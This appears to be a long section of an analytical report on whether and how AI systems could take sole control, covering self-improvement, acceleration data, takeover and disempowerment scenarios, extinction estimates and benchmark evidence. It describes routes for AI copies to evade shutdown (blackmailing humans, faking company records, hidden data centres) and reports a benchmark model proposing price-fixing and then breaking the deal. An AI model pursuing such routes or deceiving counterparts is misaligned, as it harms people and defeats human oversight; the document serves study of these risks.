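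Only one of these four routes has to work. If each had a 10% chance of success and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In reality the chances are linked, because a shortage of computer chips, for example, would hold up several routes at once. The combined probability is therefore lower than this calculation suggests.

### A lead that feeds on itself

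In 1959, I. J. Good described an "explosion" that would begin with a machine able to design a better machine. Researchers now call this process *recursive self-improvement*. It accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research more than it makes the next one harder to find.

As an invented example, suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each improvement is also 1.2 times as hard to find as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.2/1.5 = 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7. At that rate, any number of improvements would fit into 60 months. If each is instead 1.8 times as hard to find, the second and third waits lengthen to 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress slows even though research keeps getting faster.

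Research also needs computers to test ideas on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

With computing power fixed, doubling the labour raises progress by only 46%, and a tenfold increase raises it about 3.5 times. Overall AI progress also depends on training with more hardware, so doubling overall progress takes even more labour, though how much more is disputed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had estimated that researchers would need a roughly 40-fold boost, ten times the one it reported. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that working about five times as fast would be enough.

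Some delays are physical. According to outside estimates cited in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the largest training runs take three to four months. At that length, a developer can train only three or four generations of its largest model a year, one after another. Chip factories and power stations take longer to build. The Decoder reports that computing power limits the pace even in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement.

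Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks AI self-improvement probably won't run away, but he finds it credible that it could. In an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said a lot depends on what kind of work remains. If it is mostly "hill climbing", making small changes to present designs and keeping whatever helps, current models may be able to do it, and growth could then be explosive. But progress may instead need rare ideas, such as connectionism, the idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units. Ord had not yet seen models produce ideas of that kind.

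AI has solved harder mathematical problems since July, which weakens any claim that it can only recombine what it knows. But Ord had already distinguished proving a given statement from inventing the theory needed to state it, the way Claude Shannon invented information theory. The newer proofs are better evidence about the first skill than the second.

Self-improvement need not favour the system that carries it out, either. A model that helps train its successor advances its own goals only if the successor shares them, so it would have to solve a version of the alignment problem. Anthropic worries that rare cases of misalignment could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". People could lose control that way without any single agent planning it, and the last model might have quite different goals from the first.

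### How far AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people supervised the work.

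The 26% is a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the whole job would take 74% of the original time, a speedup of about 1.35 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. At a share of 90%, the same calculation gives a tenfold speedup, so most of the acceleration would come late. The calculation leaves out research that nobody would have attempted without AI, and it treats all work as equally important.

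Choosing what to try next is an important part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude picked the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code written and experiments run, because research has many other bottlenecks.

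METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how quickly Anthropic was improving its models in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

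Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computers for them, and part of the speedup comes from those computers. In the model above, doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress, and labour accounts for 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Once Tadepalli counts the extra computing power, AI's share of the speedup drops below half.

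The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, doubts that AI assistance caused the speedup. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount in late 2025, so the company may have adopted the same training method later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. It found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models.

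OpenAI has released a different kind of evidence, a record of how well its models predict text. A language model first learns to do this in a stage called pretraining, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over every small piece of the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the record and argued that developers should use loss to compare their models.

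In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right answer rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

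Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Loss also dropped in 2026 without a matching jump in the broader capability scores. METR researchers suggest that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Techkoll's Swedish summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

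The sample of code was also small. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it is.

Even if the bend in the curve is real, loss data cannot show what caused it. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power took effect at the same time. That would produce the same curve with no help from AI. The loss data are therefore good evidence that pretraining improved quickly at one company, but weak evidence that AI has begun to improve itself. METR's inside assessment bears more directly on that question.

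Outsiders might learn of a runaway process late. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out, and that evidence depends on what companies choose to release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its models as they stood on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

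### Whether a lead becomes decisive

Many people expect the first developer of very capable AI to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the reasoning in *Against racing to AGI*, where AGI means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. On this argument, AGI would automate most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems would speed up economic and technological progress. The developer's economic superiority would then turn into military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers.

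A rival slightly behind the leader may be close enough to resist, depending on how fast both are improving. Suppose two developers improve at the same rate and one is six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. Much of the dispute about decisive leads is therefore a dispute about diminishing returns to self-improvement. Someone who expects runaway self-improvement will expect even a short lead to be decisive, while someone who expects steady progress will not.

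So far, the lead in AI has changed hands. On nostalgebraist's reading of the capability scores, OpenAI overtook its competitors after its 2024 speedup and led for a while, until Anthropic later sped up too and caught up with it. Companies can catch up by hiring each other's staff and rediscovering each other's methods. An AI system trying to keep its lead would have to prevent this, probably by interfering with rival laboratories, and the interference would reveal what it was doing.

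Rivals may also act before the leader is ready. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if states believe an adversary's AGI would lead to domination, they have an incentive to start a war to prevent it. A country with worse AI could still use nuclear weapons to destroy data centres. Ord thinks it is unworkable for one country to build superintelligence first and use it to disarm the other.

A superintelligent system might also need years to turn its intelligence into practical power. Ord compares a new system to a brilliant 21-year-old graduate. It could be the best candidate for an entry-level job in politics, finance or journalism but a poor choice to run Apple, because it would lack the relationships, the trust and the knowledge of the company's culture. He estimates that it would need between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, before it could work at a senior level. Copies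 could pool their experience, and simulations could shorten the wait, but even many copies could not learn from events that have not happened yet.

This objection is stronger against a plan that involves running companies and governments than against one that relies on hacking or weapons. A system does not need to understand Apple's culture to break into its servers. It would still need to know how people respond to an attack, and it might have few chances to practise.

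Most of this debate concerns states that control their AI. In the sole-control scenario, a developer holds the lead at first, and the AI system has to take over that lead or exploit it in secret. The developer's staff would have closer access to the system than any foreign rival, and could stop it if they noticed in time.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could overpower humanity without being smarter than people. His argument rests on the difference between what it takes to train a system and what it takes to run one:

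number of copies = computing power used in training ÷ computing power to run one copy for a year

Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that the first human-level system will arrive around 2036 and be able to do anything a remote worker could do. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

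To match the whole working-age population, the copies would need 10 to 20 times as much computing power (about four doublings), or software that much more efficient. Karnofsky expects them to get there by earning money to buy or rent hardware and by researching ways to make the software more efficient.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. If each needs 100 times as much as he assumed, there would be several million copies instead of several hundred million. Reasoning models make this a serious possibility, because they get better answers by doing more computation for each question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as ordinary users can. There may therefore be enough computing power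 to run only a much smaller number of copies at their best. A few million skilled workers who cooperate perfectly would still be formidable.

Karnofsky admits that an obvious revolt would lead people to attack or shut down the few places where most servers stand, which makes things harder for the copies. So the copies would first need property of their own, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting servers and buying land for them in a human's name. Or they might break into a company's systems and fake its records, so that they appeared to be working for the company while using its machines for themselves. From such a base they could make money, recruit more allies and develop weapons.

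Any of these steps could fail. A human ally might go to the police, and a data centre's electricity bill is hard to hide. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the copies to a population before a revolution, which behaves itself until it sees a real chance of winning. But many revolts fail because informers give them away or because groups who all dislike the government cannot agree on a plan, and the copies could fail for similar reasons.

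The hardest question to settle is whether the copies would cooperate. Karnofsky assumes they would, because he is asking only what would happen if AI systems coordinated against people. Copies of one model with one goal would count as a single agent in Bostrom's sense, so they might cooperate easily, but systems from different developers might have incompatible goals. If ten equally strong groups of AI systems had opposed goals, any group that acted alone would have a tenth of the AI resources and would face the other nine groups as well as humanity.

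Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if their AI systems were willing to work together against them. Ten groups of AI systems could indeed agree to divide the world and leave people with nothing, but each group would have to trust the others to keep the agreement. Even then, the result would not be sole control unless the groups merged their goals or one later defeated the rest.

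### Outgrowing everyone else

A system might gain most of the world's resources without attacking anyone. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that earn money from research and trading on financial markets, then reinvest it, until their "virtual economy" is at least as big as the human one. This route only requires AI-held resources to keep growing faster than everyone else's.

Let *R* be the ratio of AI-held resources to all others. If AI-held resources grow at a rate *g* each year and the rest at a rate *h*, then after *t* years

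*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*))^*t*

If AI-held resources grow 30% a year and all other resources grow 3%, the AI share rises from 1% to 99% in about 40 years. Over that time, the ratio of AI-held to other resources goes from 1/99 to 99, an increase by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.3/1.03, or about 1.262, each year, so the increase takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.262 ≈ 39.5 years. If AI-held resources double every year while the rest still grow 3%, it takes about 14 years.

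| Years from the start | AI share at 30% growth | AI share if doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 22% |
| 10 | 9% | 89% |
| 14 | 21% | 99% |
| 20 | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 99% | over 99.9% |

These growth rates are illustrative, not measured. With a smaller advantage, the same change takes far longer, at 140 years for 10% growth against 3% and nearly 480 years for 5% against 3%. It also takes longer from a smaller starting share. A system that began with a millionth of the world's resources would need about 80 years at 30% growth, including 40 years to reach 1%.

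In this calculation, other people's holdings grow at 3% a year and more than triple in 40 years, even as their share of the total falls from 99% to 1%. They might see little reason to object, especially if AI companies sold them useful things.

But total resources grow 364-fold over the same period. Overall growth starts at about 3.3% a year, passes 16% when the AI share reaches half, and ends close to 30%. A trading system can beat the market by winning money from other traders, but only while there are enough of them. An agent that already owns half of everything can keep up this pace only by producing more, which requires mines, factories and power stations. If physical production cannot grow at close to 30% a year, the calculation fails long before the AI share reaches 99%.

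It also leaves out resources in fixed supply, such as land. The agent has to buy land from its owners, who can refuse to sell or charge more as it becomes scarce. A law that barred AI-run companies from owning farmland would keep their share at zero, however rich they became. To control all resources, the agent would need every owner to sell, or it would have to take the rest by force.

Taxes slow the process down. If a 50% tax on gains cut the 30% growth rate to 15%, the change would take about 83 years. To hold the ratio steady, a government would have to take about 21% of AI-held resources every year, since 1.3 × 0.79 is about 1.03. If the system doubled its holdings every year, the levy would have to be about 49%. Neither figure includes what people would gain from spending the revenue.

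Finally, the formula does not distinguish between running something and owning it. The law generally treats an AI system as property, so its earnings belong to the company or person that operates it. Shareholders can spend the profits instead of reinvesting them, courts can freeze accounts, and a government can break up the company or seize its assets. At 30% growth, shareholders and authorities would have about 20 years to act before the AI share reached half. A system that depended on this route would have to keep its owners and the authorities content throughout, or hide behind human allies as Karnofsky describes.

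### A gradual handover

People might also give up control without any system trying to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, each AI system does what some person intends, but competition and coordination failures push people to rely on AI more and more, until human feedback and control no longer affect how society works.

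Suppose two firms use AI to buy supplies, and a manager at each firm approves every order. One firm drops the approval step, fills its orders a day sooner and wins customers, so the other has to do the same. Later the firms let AI set prices, choose suppliers and decide whom to hire. A manager could take back any of these decisions, but the firm would then lose business to competitors that still left them to AI. After some years, nobody at either firm may understand the business well enough to run it without AI. As Wiener described, the managers could then still switch the AI off but would know too little to decide when to do so.

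This route avoids several obstacles that the others face. It does not require a secret plan, a data centre hidden from the authorities or even a misaligned system. It also does not require a lead over rivals, since rivalry drives it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that it rests on different assumptions from a takeover by misaligned AI, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the other.

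It can still break down. Governments can require every firm to have a person approve certain decisions, so that no firm gains an advantage by being the first to stop. Customers and insurers may insist on someone they can hold responsible. Ord's point about experience also applies, since firms have little reason to give senior decisions to a system that performs like a talented beginner. The handover would also happen faster in some places than in others, leaving some people with the knowledge and means to take control back.

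A gradual handover tends to leave power with many AI systems that work for competing firms and states, so it does not lead straight to sole control. It could still lead there if most of those systems were copies of the same model, because the copies might share a goal that no customer had asked for. Nobody would have decided to put one agent in charge, since each firm would think it had its own assistant. In a similar scenario from Karnofsky, people do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful because it is profitable. Sole control would be less likely if firms bought from several unrelated developers, provided the developers had not trained their models in ways that gave them the same flaws.

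## What people would be left with

An AI system could take sole control by any of these routes and still leave people fed, healthy and at peace, so whether its control would harm them is a separate question. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, found that writers had comparatively neglected this question. Most had tried to show that AI systems might seize vast power, which is not enough to show that people would lose their own power.

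### Three kinds of disempowerment

An agent has *power to* do things when many different actions are open to it, and *power over* others when it can make them do what they otherwise would not. An agent can gain power to do things without making anyone else worse off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while patients gain years of life. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power to do things, so it does not directly imply that people would lose out.

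Bales distinguishes three ways in which they might:

- *Domination*: the system has illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs the players with their consent, and for their benefit, does not dominate them. A system that directed people for its own ends probably would.
- *Incapacitation*: people can no longer build good lives, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form friendships.
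- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity no longer has any influence over the direction of civilisation.

If AI has sole control of all resources, people are disenfranchised by definition. They are also dominated if, as some philosophers hold, being able to control people is enough to dominate them. But sole control doesn't determine whether people could still live well from day to day.

Each loss depends on different facts about the system. To actively dominate people, the system would have to be in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to benefit from their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Force would also have to work better than trade.

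Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend more on how far the system's goals extend than on whether people are useful or dangerous to it. A trading system with the goal of making as much money as possible, forever, has a use for everything people own, while one designed only to give good advice on a single trade within the next minute does not. A system with far-reaching goals could strip the land people live on even if they were neither useful nor dangerous. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems have such goals and far exceed human abilities, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

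### From a protected share to extinction

In the mildest outcome, people keep some resources and run their own affairs. Bales imagines humanity in charge of the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. A system might leave people this share out of some small concern for their freedom, or because they had weapons destructive enough to make taking the Earth too risky. In the second case, the system would not control the Earth, because people there could still refuse it.

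People might instead live only as long as the system allowed, and it could take away anything they had. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, compares them to horses. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and they survive today because some people enjoy having them around. How the system treated people would depend on why it kept them. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), points out that a system with very little concern for people might boil the oceans but keep people alive in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. Soares also writes that a system that cared about something *like* humans might replace them with a version it preferred, much as the agent in the Bit Universe overwrote the pattern people wanted.

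People could also die as a side effect of construction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk from the institute where Soares works, warns that waste heat from fast-growing industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. For a rough calculation, humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If a system's factories began at 20 terawatts and doubled every month, after about 13 months they would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat, the average surface temperature would rise from about 15°C to nearly 70°C. This could happen even if the system didn't want anyone dead, as long as it valued people too little to slow down or build elsewhere.

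Finally, a system might kill people because they threaten it. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and that killing them looks easier than watching them all for ever. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that a system with so many resources could easily provide several superintelligent guards for every person. His reply is convincing for a system that has already won, but a weaker one, still unsure of winning, has more reason to kill. Greenblatt likewise expects more deaths during a takeover if the AI systems are less powerful. People would therefore be most at risk of being killed as a threat until the system had full control, and of being killed by its construction projects after that.

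### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Tipler was right that there is plenty to use besides the Earth, which receives very little of the Sun's light. If *r* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, the share is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² ≈ (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Just under half a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. If a system captured all the rest, leaving this share for the Earth would be like giving up 45 cents out of every billion dollars.

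Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that giving up even a little is still a loss to an agent that gets nothing in return. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion comes to $77, but nobody can count on Arnault to send them $77 just because he can afford it.

A system that cared about people could keep them alive even if it had only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the size of the solar system hardly matters to this argument. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of that sunlight.

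Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that abundance alone would protect people, but it leaves open whether a system would care about them at all. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, addressed this question in a comment on Soares's essay. He guessed that a system would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, even a very slight preference for or against people would decide whether it killed them.

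Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, less than people would willingly spend on many causes, including helping aliens and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that ruled out some slight concern for people. Soares thought that making a system care even a little about people, and keep caring as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

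Sparing people would probably set an AI system back more through delay than through lost sunlight. Greenblatt expects that keeping them alive would slow the system's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A patient system would lose almost nothing from a month's delay. If it planned to expand for ten billion years and lost ground evenly over that time, it would lose about eight trillionths of the total.

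If an impatient system valued each year's results 10% less than the previous year's, a month's delay would reduce the value it expected by nearly 1%, about a billion times the loss for a patient system. Greenblatt adds that impatience would make a system less interested in a long takeover and more willing to accept a deal.

Competition also means that an AI system loses more by protecting people. Suppose two systems each double their resources every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its share of the total falls from a half to a third. Christiano thought conflict between AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A system that already had sole control would have no rivals, so it could be much gentler, provided people had survived the contest.

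Greenblatt puts these considerations together in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If misaligned AI systems take over, he guesses that there is a 25% chance of extinction. If people do not go extinct, he expects about 35% of them to die. The overall expected share of deaths is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive at the time. Industrial expansion accounts for most of the extinction risk. Deaths in the takeover itself and active hostility towards people add about four or five percentage points each.

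The estimate depends heavily on how likely the AI is to care about keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that it would have at least a slight motive to do so, either from its training or because others, such as aliens it later met, would reward it. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%. One reader commented that the chance of any such motive was no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the result to 12%.

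MIRI's research leaders are far more pessimistic and put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. No experiment has yet shown how an AI system would treat people it no longer needed, so these estimates mostly reflect how confident each side is in its view of an AI's motives.

### Trade and its limits

People might also survive because they had something to sell. Under the economic principle of *comparative advantage*, even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

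An AI system might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that aims to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every task. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers, because that frees computing power for finding primes. But if it is short of energy, it gains nothing by hiring them, because people need energy to live and the system could do the same work with less.

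Comparative advantage assumes that both parties will still exist if they don't trade. Suppose a worker needs 10 units of energy a day to stay alive, and the worker's labour saves the system 4. If the worker will use the 10 units anyway, the system gains by trading 2 units for the labour. But if the system can take all 10, it gains more by letting the worker die. MIRI makes the same objection using the example of horses, since people did not keep employing them at a lower wage once they had cars.

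Bales points out that seizing resources by war is risky even for the stronger side, and that people would fight back with the help of any AI systems they still controlled. Nations often trade for what they could try to seize. But once an AI has sole control, most of these risks are gone, so trade is more useful for discouraging a takeover than for protecting people after one.

### Property and contract rights for AI systems

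Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to use trade in this way. They model the present relationship between people and a misaligned system as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An attack here means an attempt to defeat the other side permanently, so it includes shutting the system down or changing its goals.

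| | People attack | People leave the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| The system attacks | 1,000 each | System 5,000, people 0 |
| The system leaves people alone | System 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In an illustrative example, if people attack, the system gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. It therefore attacks in both cases, and so do people. Threatening it with legal penalties does little good, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A peace treaty would not help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

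Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A system could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each trade is worth 3, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, more than a successful attack. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today.

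In their calculation, a distant trade is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally only mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only for small discounts. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. To exceed that total, a system that traded 100 times a year would have to discount the future by less than about 6% a year. More frequent trade allows a much steeper discount, up to about 45% a year at 1,000 trades a year.

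Trust is a further problem, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, and the system thinks people will keep the peace with probability *p*. Trading is then the better choice only if

6,000*p* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be above one half. If trade is worth 10,000, *p* has to be above only one sixth. Salib and Goldstein accept that both sides could still end up fighting, and they argue that granting legal rights would signal that people intended to keep the peace.

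The model also assumes that the winner of a war gets a single payoff, while traders keep earning. But a victorious system might build machines to do the work people used to do. If it earned 3 or more from them in the time each trade would have taken, the total gains from peace would never catch up with those from war. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would protect no one once people had nothing left to sell, and they limit their proposal to moderately powerful systems, which cannot be sure of winning a war.

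Property rights would also let an AI system keep and reinvest its earnings, which removes a legal obstacle to growing richer than everyone else. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their affairs wholly private. Those limits would slow a system down, but it could still buy land and factories. The proposal would give AI systems less reason to take over violently but would make it easier for them to do so lawfully, so a government that adopted it would probably also need to tax or cap what they could own.

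### Whether control by a good AI would be a loss

The harms described so far all come from a system that cares too little about people or values the wrong things about them. An essay in the magazine Skeptic argues that an ambitious system would not be dangerous if its designers could give it everything people value, because it would then want to avoid the outcomes people fear. In a footnote to their 2025 book, quoted in Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder". They object to attempting this before anyone knows how to do it safely.

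Human control is not always worth preserving. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing power is very different from a democracy losing it. Someone who expects people to use advanced technology for war or oppression might reasonably prefer rule by a kind AI.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, disagrees. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he writes that a future controlled by AI would not be good even if people were well off. He wants AI systems to have good character, but would not rely on it to protect people from abuses of power. An AI system in a secure facility may know only what its operators tell it, while a human official can go home, talk to the neighbours and read the news. Barak also thinks it undemocratic for companies to design AI systems that take such decisions out of people's hands.

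His objection to AI rule in itself will persuade only people who value self-government for its own sake. But people who care only about how well their lives go also have reason to want the power to correct mistakes. A system's good behaviour under human control is poor evidence of what it would do without that control, so, as MIRI argues, the decisive test would come only once the system had a real chance to take over.

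Even a system that passed might go wrong later. Suppose there is a 1% chance each decade that its judgement departs seriously from what is good for people. Over a thousand years, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If people could overrule the system, they would suffer until they noticed the error and corrected it. Under sole control, they would have to hope that the system recognised the error.

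A system with good values might well listen to people and change its mind. It might even let them overrule it, but then it would not have sole control. Anyone who defends sole control by a good AI therefore has to explain why people should not keep a veto. One possible answer is that people might use the veto to restart an arms race or build a worse system. That risk is real, and how much it matters depends on whether people are more likely to misuse a veto or to need one.

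Bales also suggests that if AI systems came to have interests that mattered morally, and far outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the say. But he adds that this would not make it desirable to create such a society.

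## What AI systems have done with money, computing power and access so far

AI systems already manage servers, run small businesses and spend other people's money. Their record bears on three questions: whether a system can acquire resources, whether it tries to without being asked, and how much people hand over willingly. These are separate because a model might be good at making money but do so only when told to, or might keep trying unasked but lack the skill to succeed. A system also has less need to take resources if people already trust it with their bank accounts.

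### Making money in a simulated year

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems, built Vending-Bench 2 to test whether a model can keep a small business going over a long period. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is the money in the bank at the end. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists difficulties that include hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

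In late July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the rankings with an average final balance of $11,181.87 over five runs, about 22 times its starting money. That is about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would reach. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best ones can probably do better now.

Futurism describes an earlier trial with real money, in which one AI agent ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

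To operate independently, a system would also need computers to run on. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests whether models can copy themselves and keep the copies running. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites it among the evidence that leading models can acquire resources, set up computing power and keep running when a prompt or supporting software directs them to. These results are evidence only of ability, because the testers asked for the behaviour.

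### Price-fixing and broken agreements

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models sell in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other. On 24 July 2026, Andon Labs matched Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each model was told that its competitors were AI systems but not which ones.

According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. In a hypothetical market where 300 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal, each seller would make 100 × $0.65 = $65 a day at $2.15. A seller that undercut the others by a cent would serve all 300 customers and make 300 × $0.64 =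 $192 a day, at least until the others responded.

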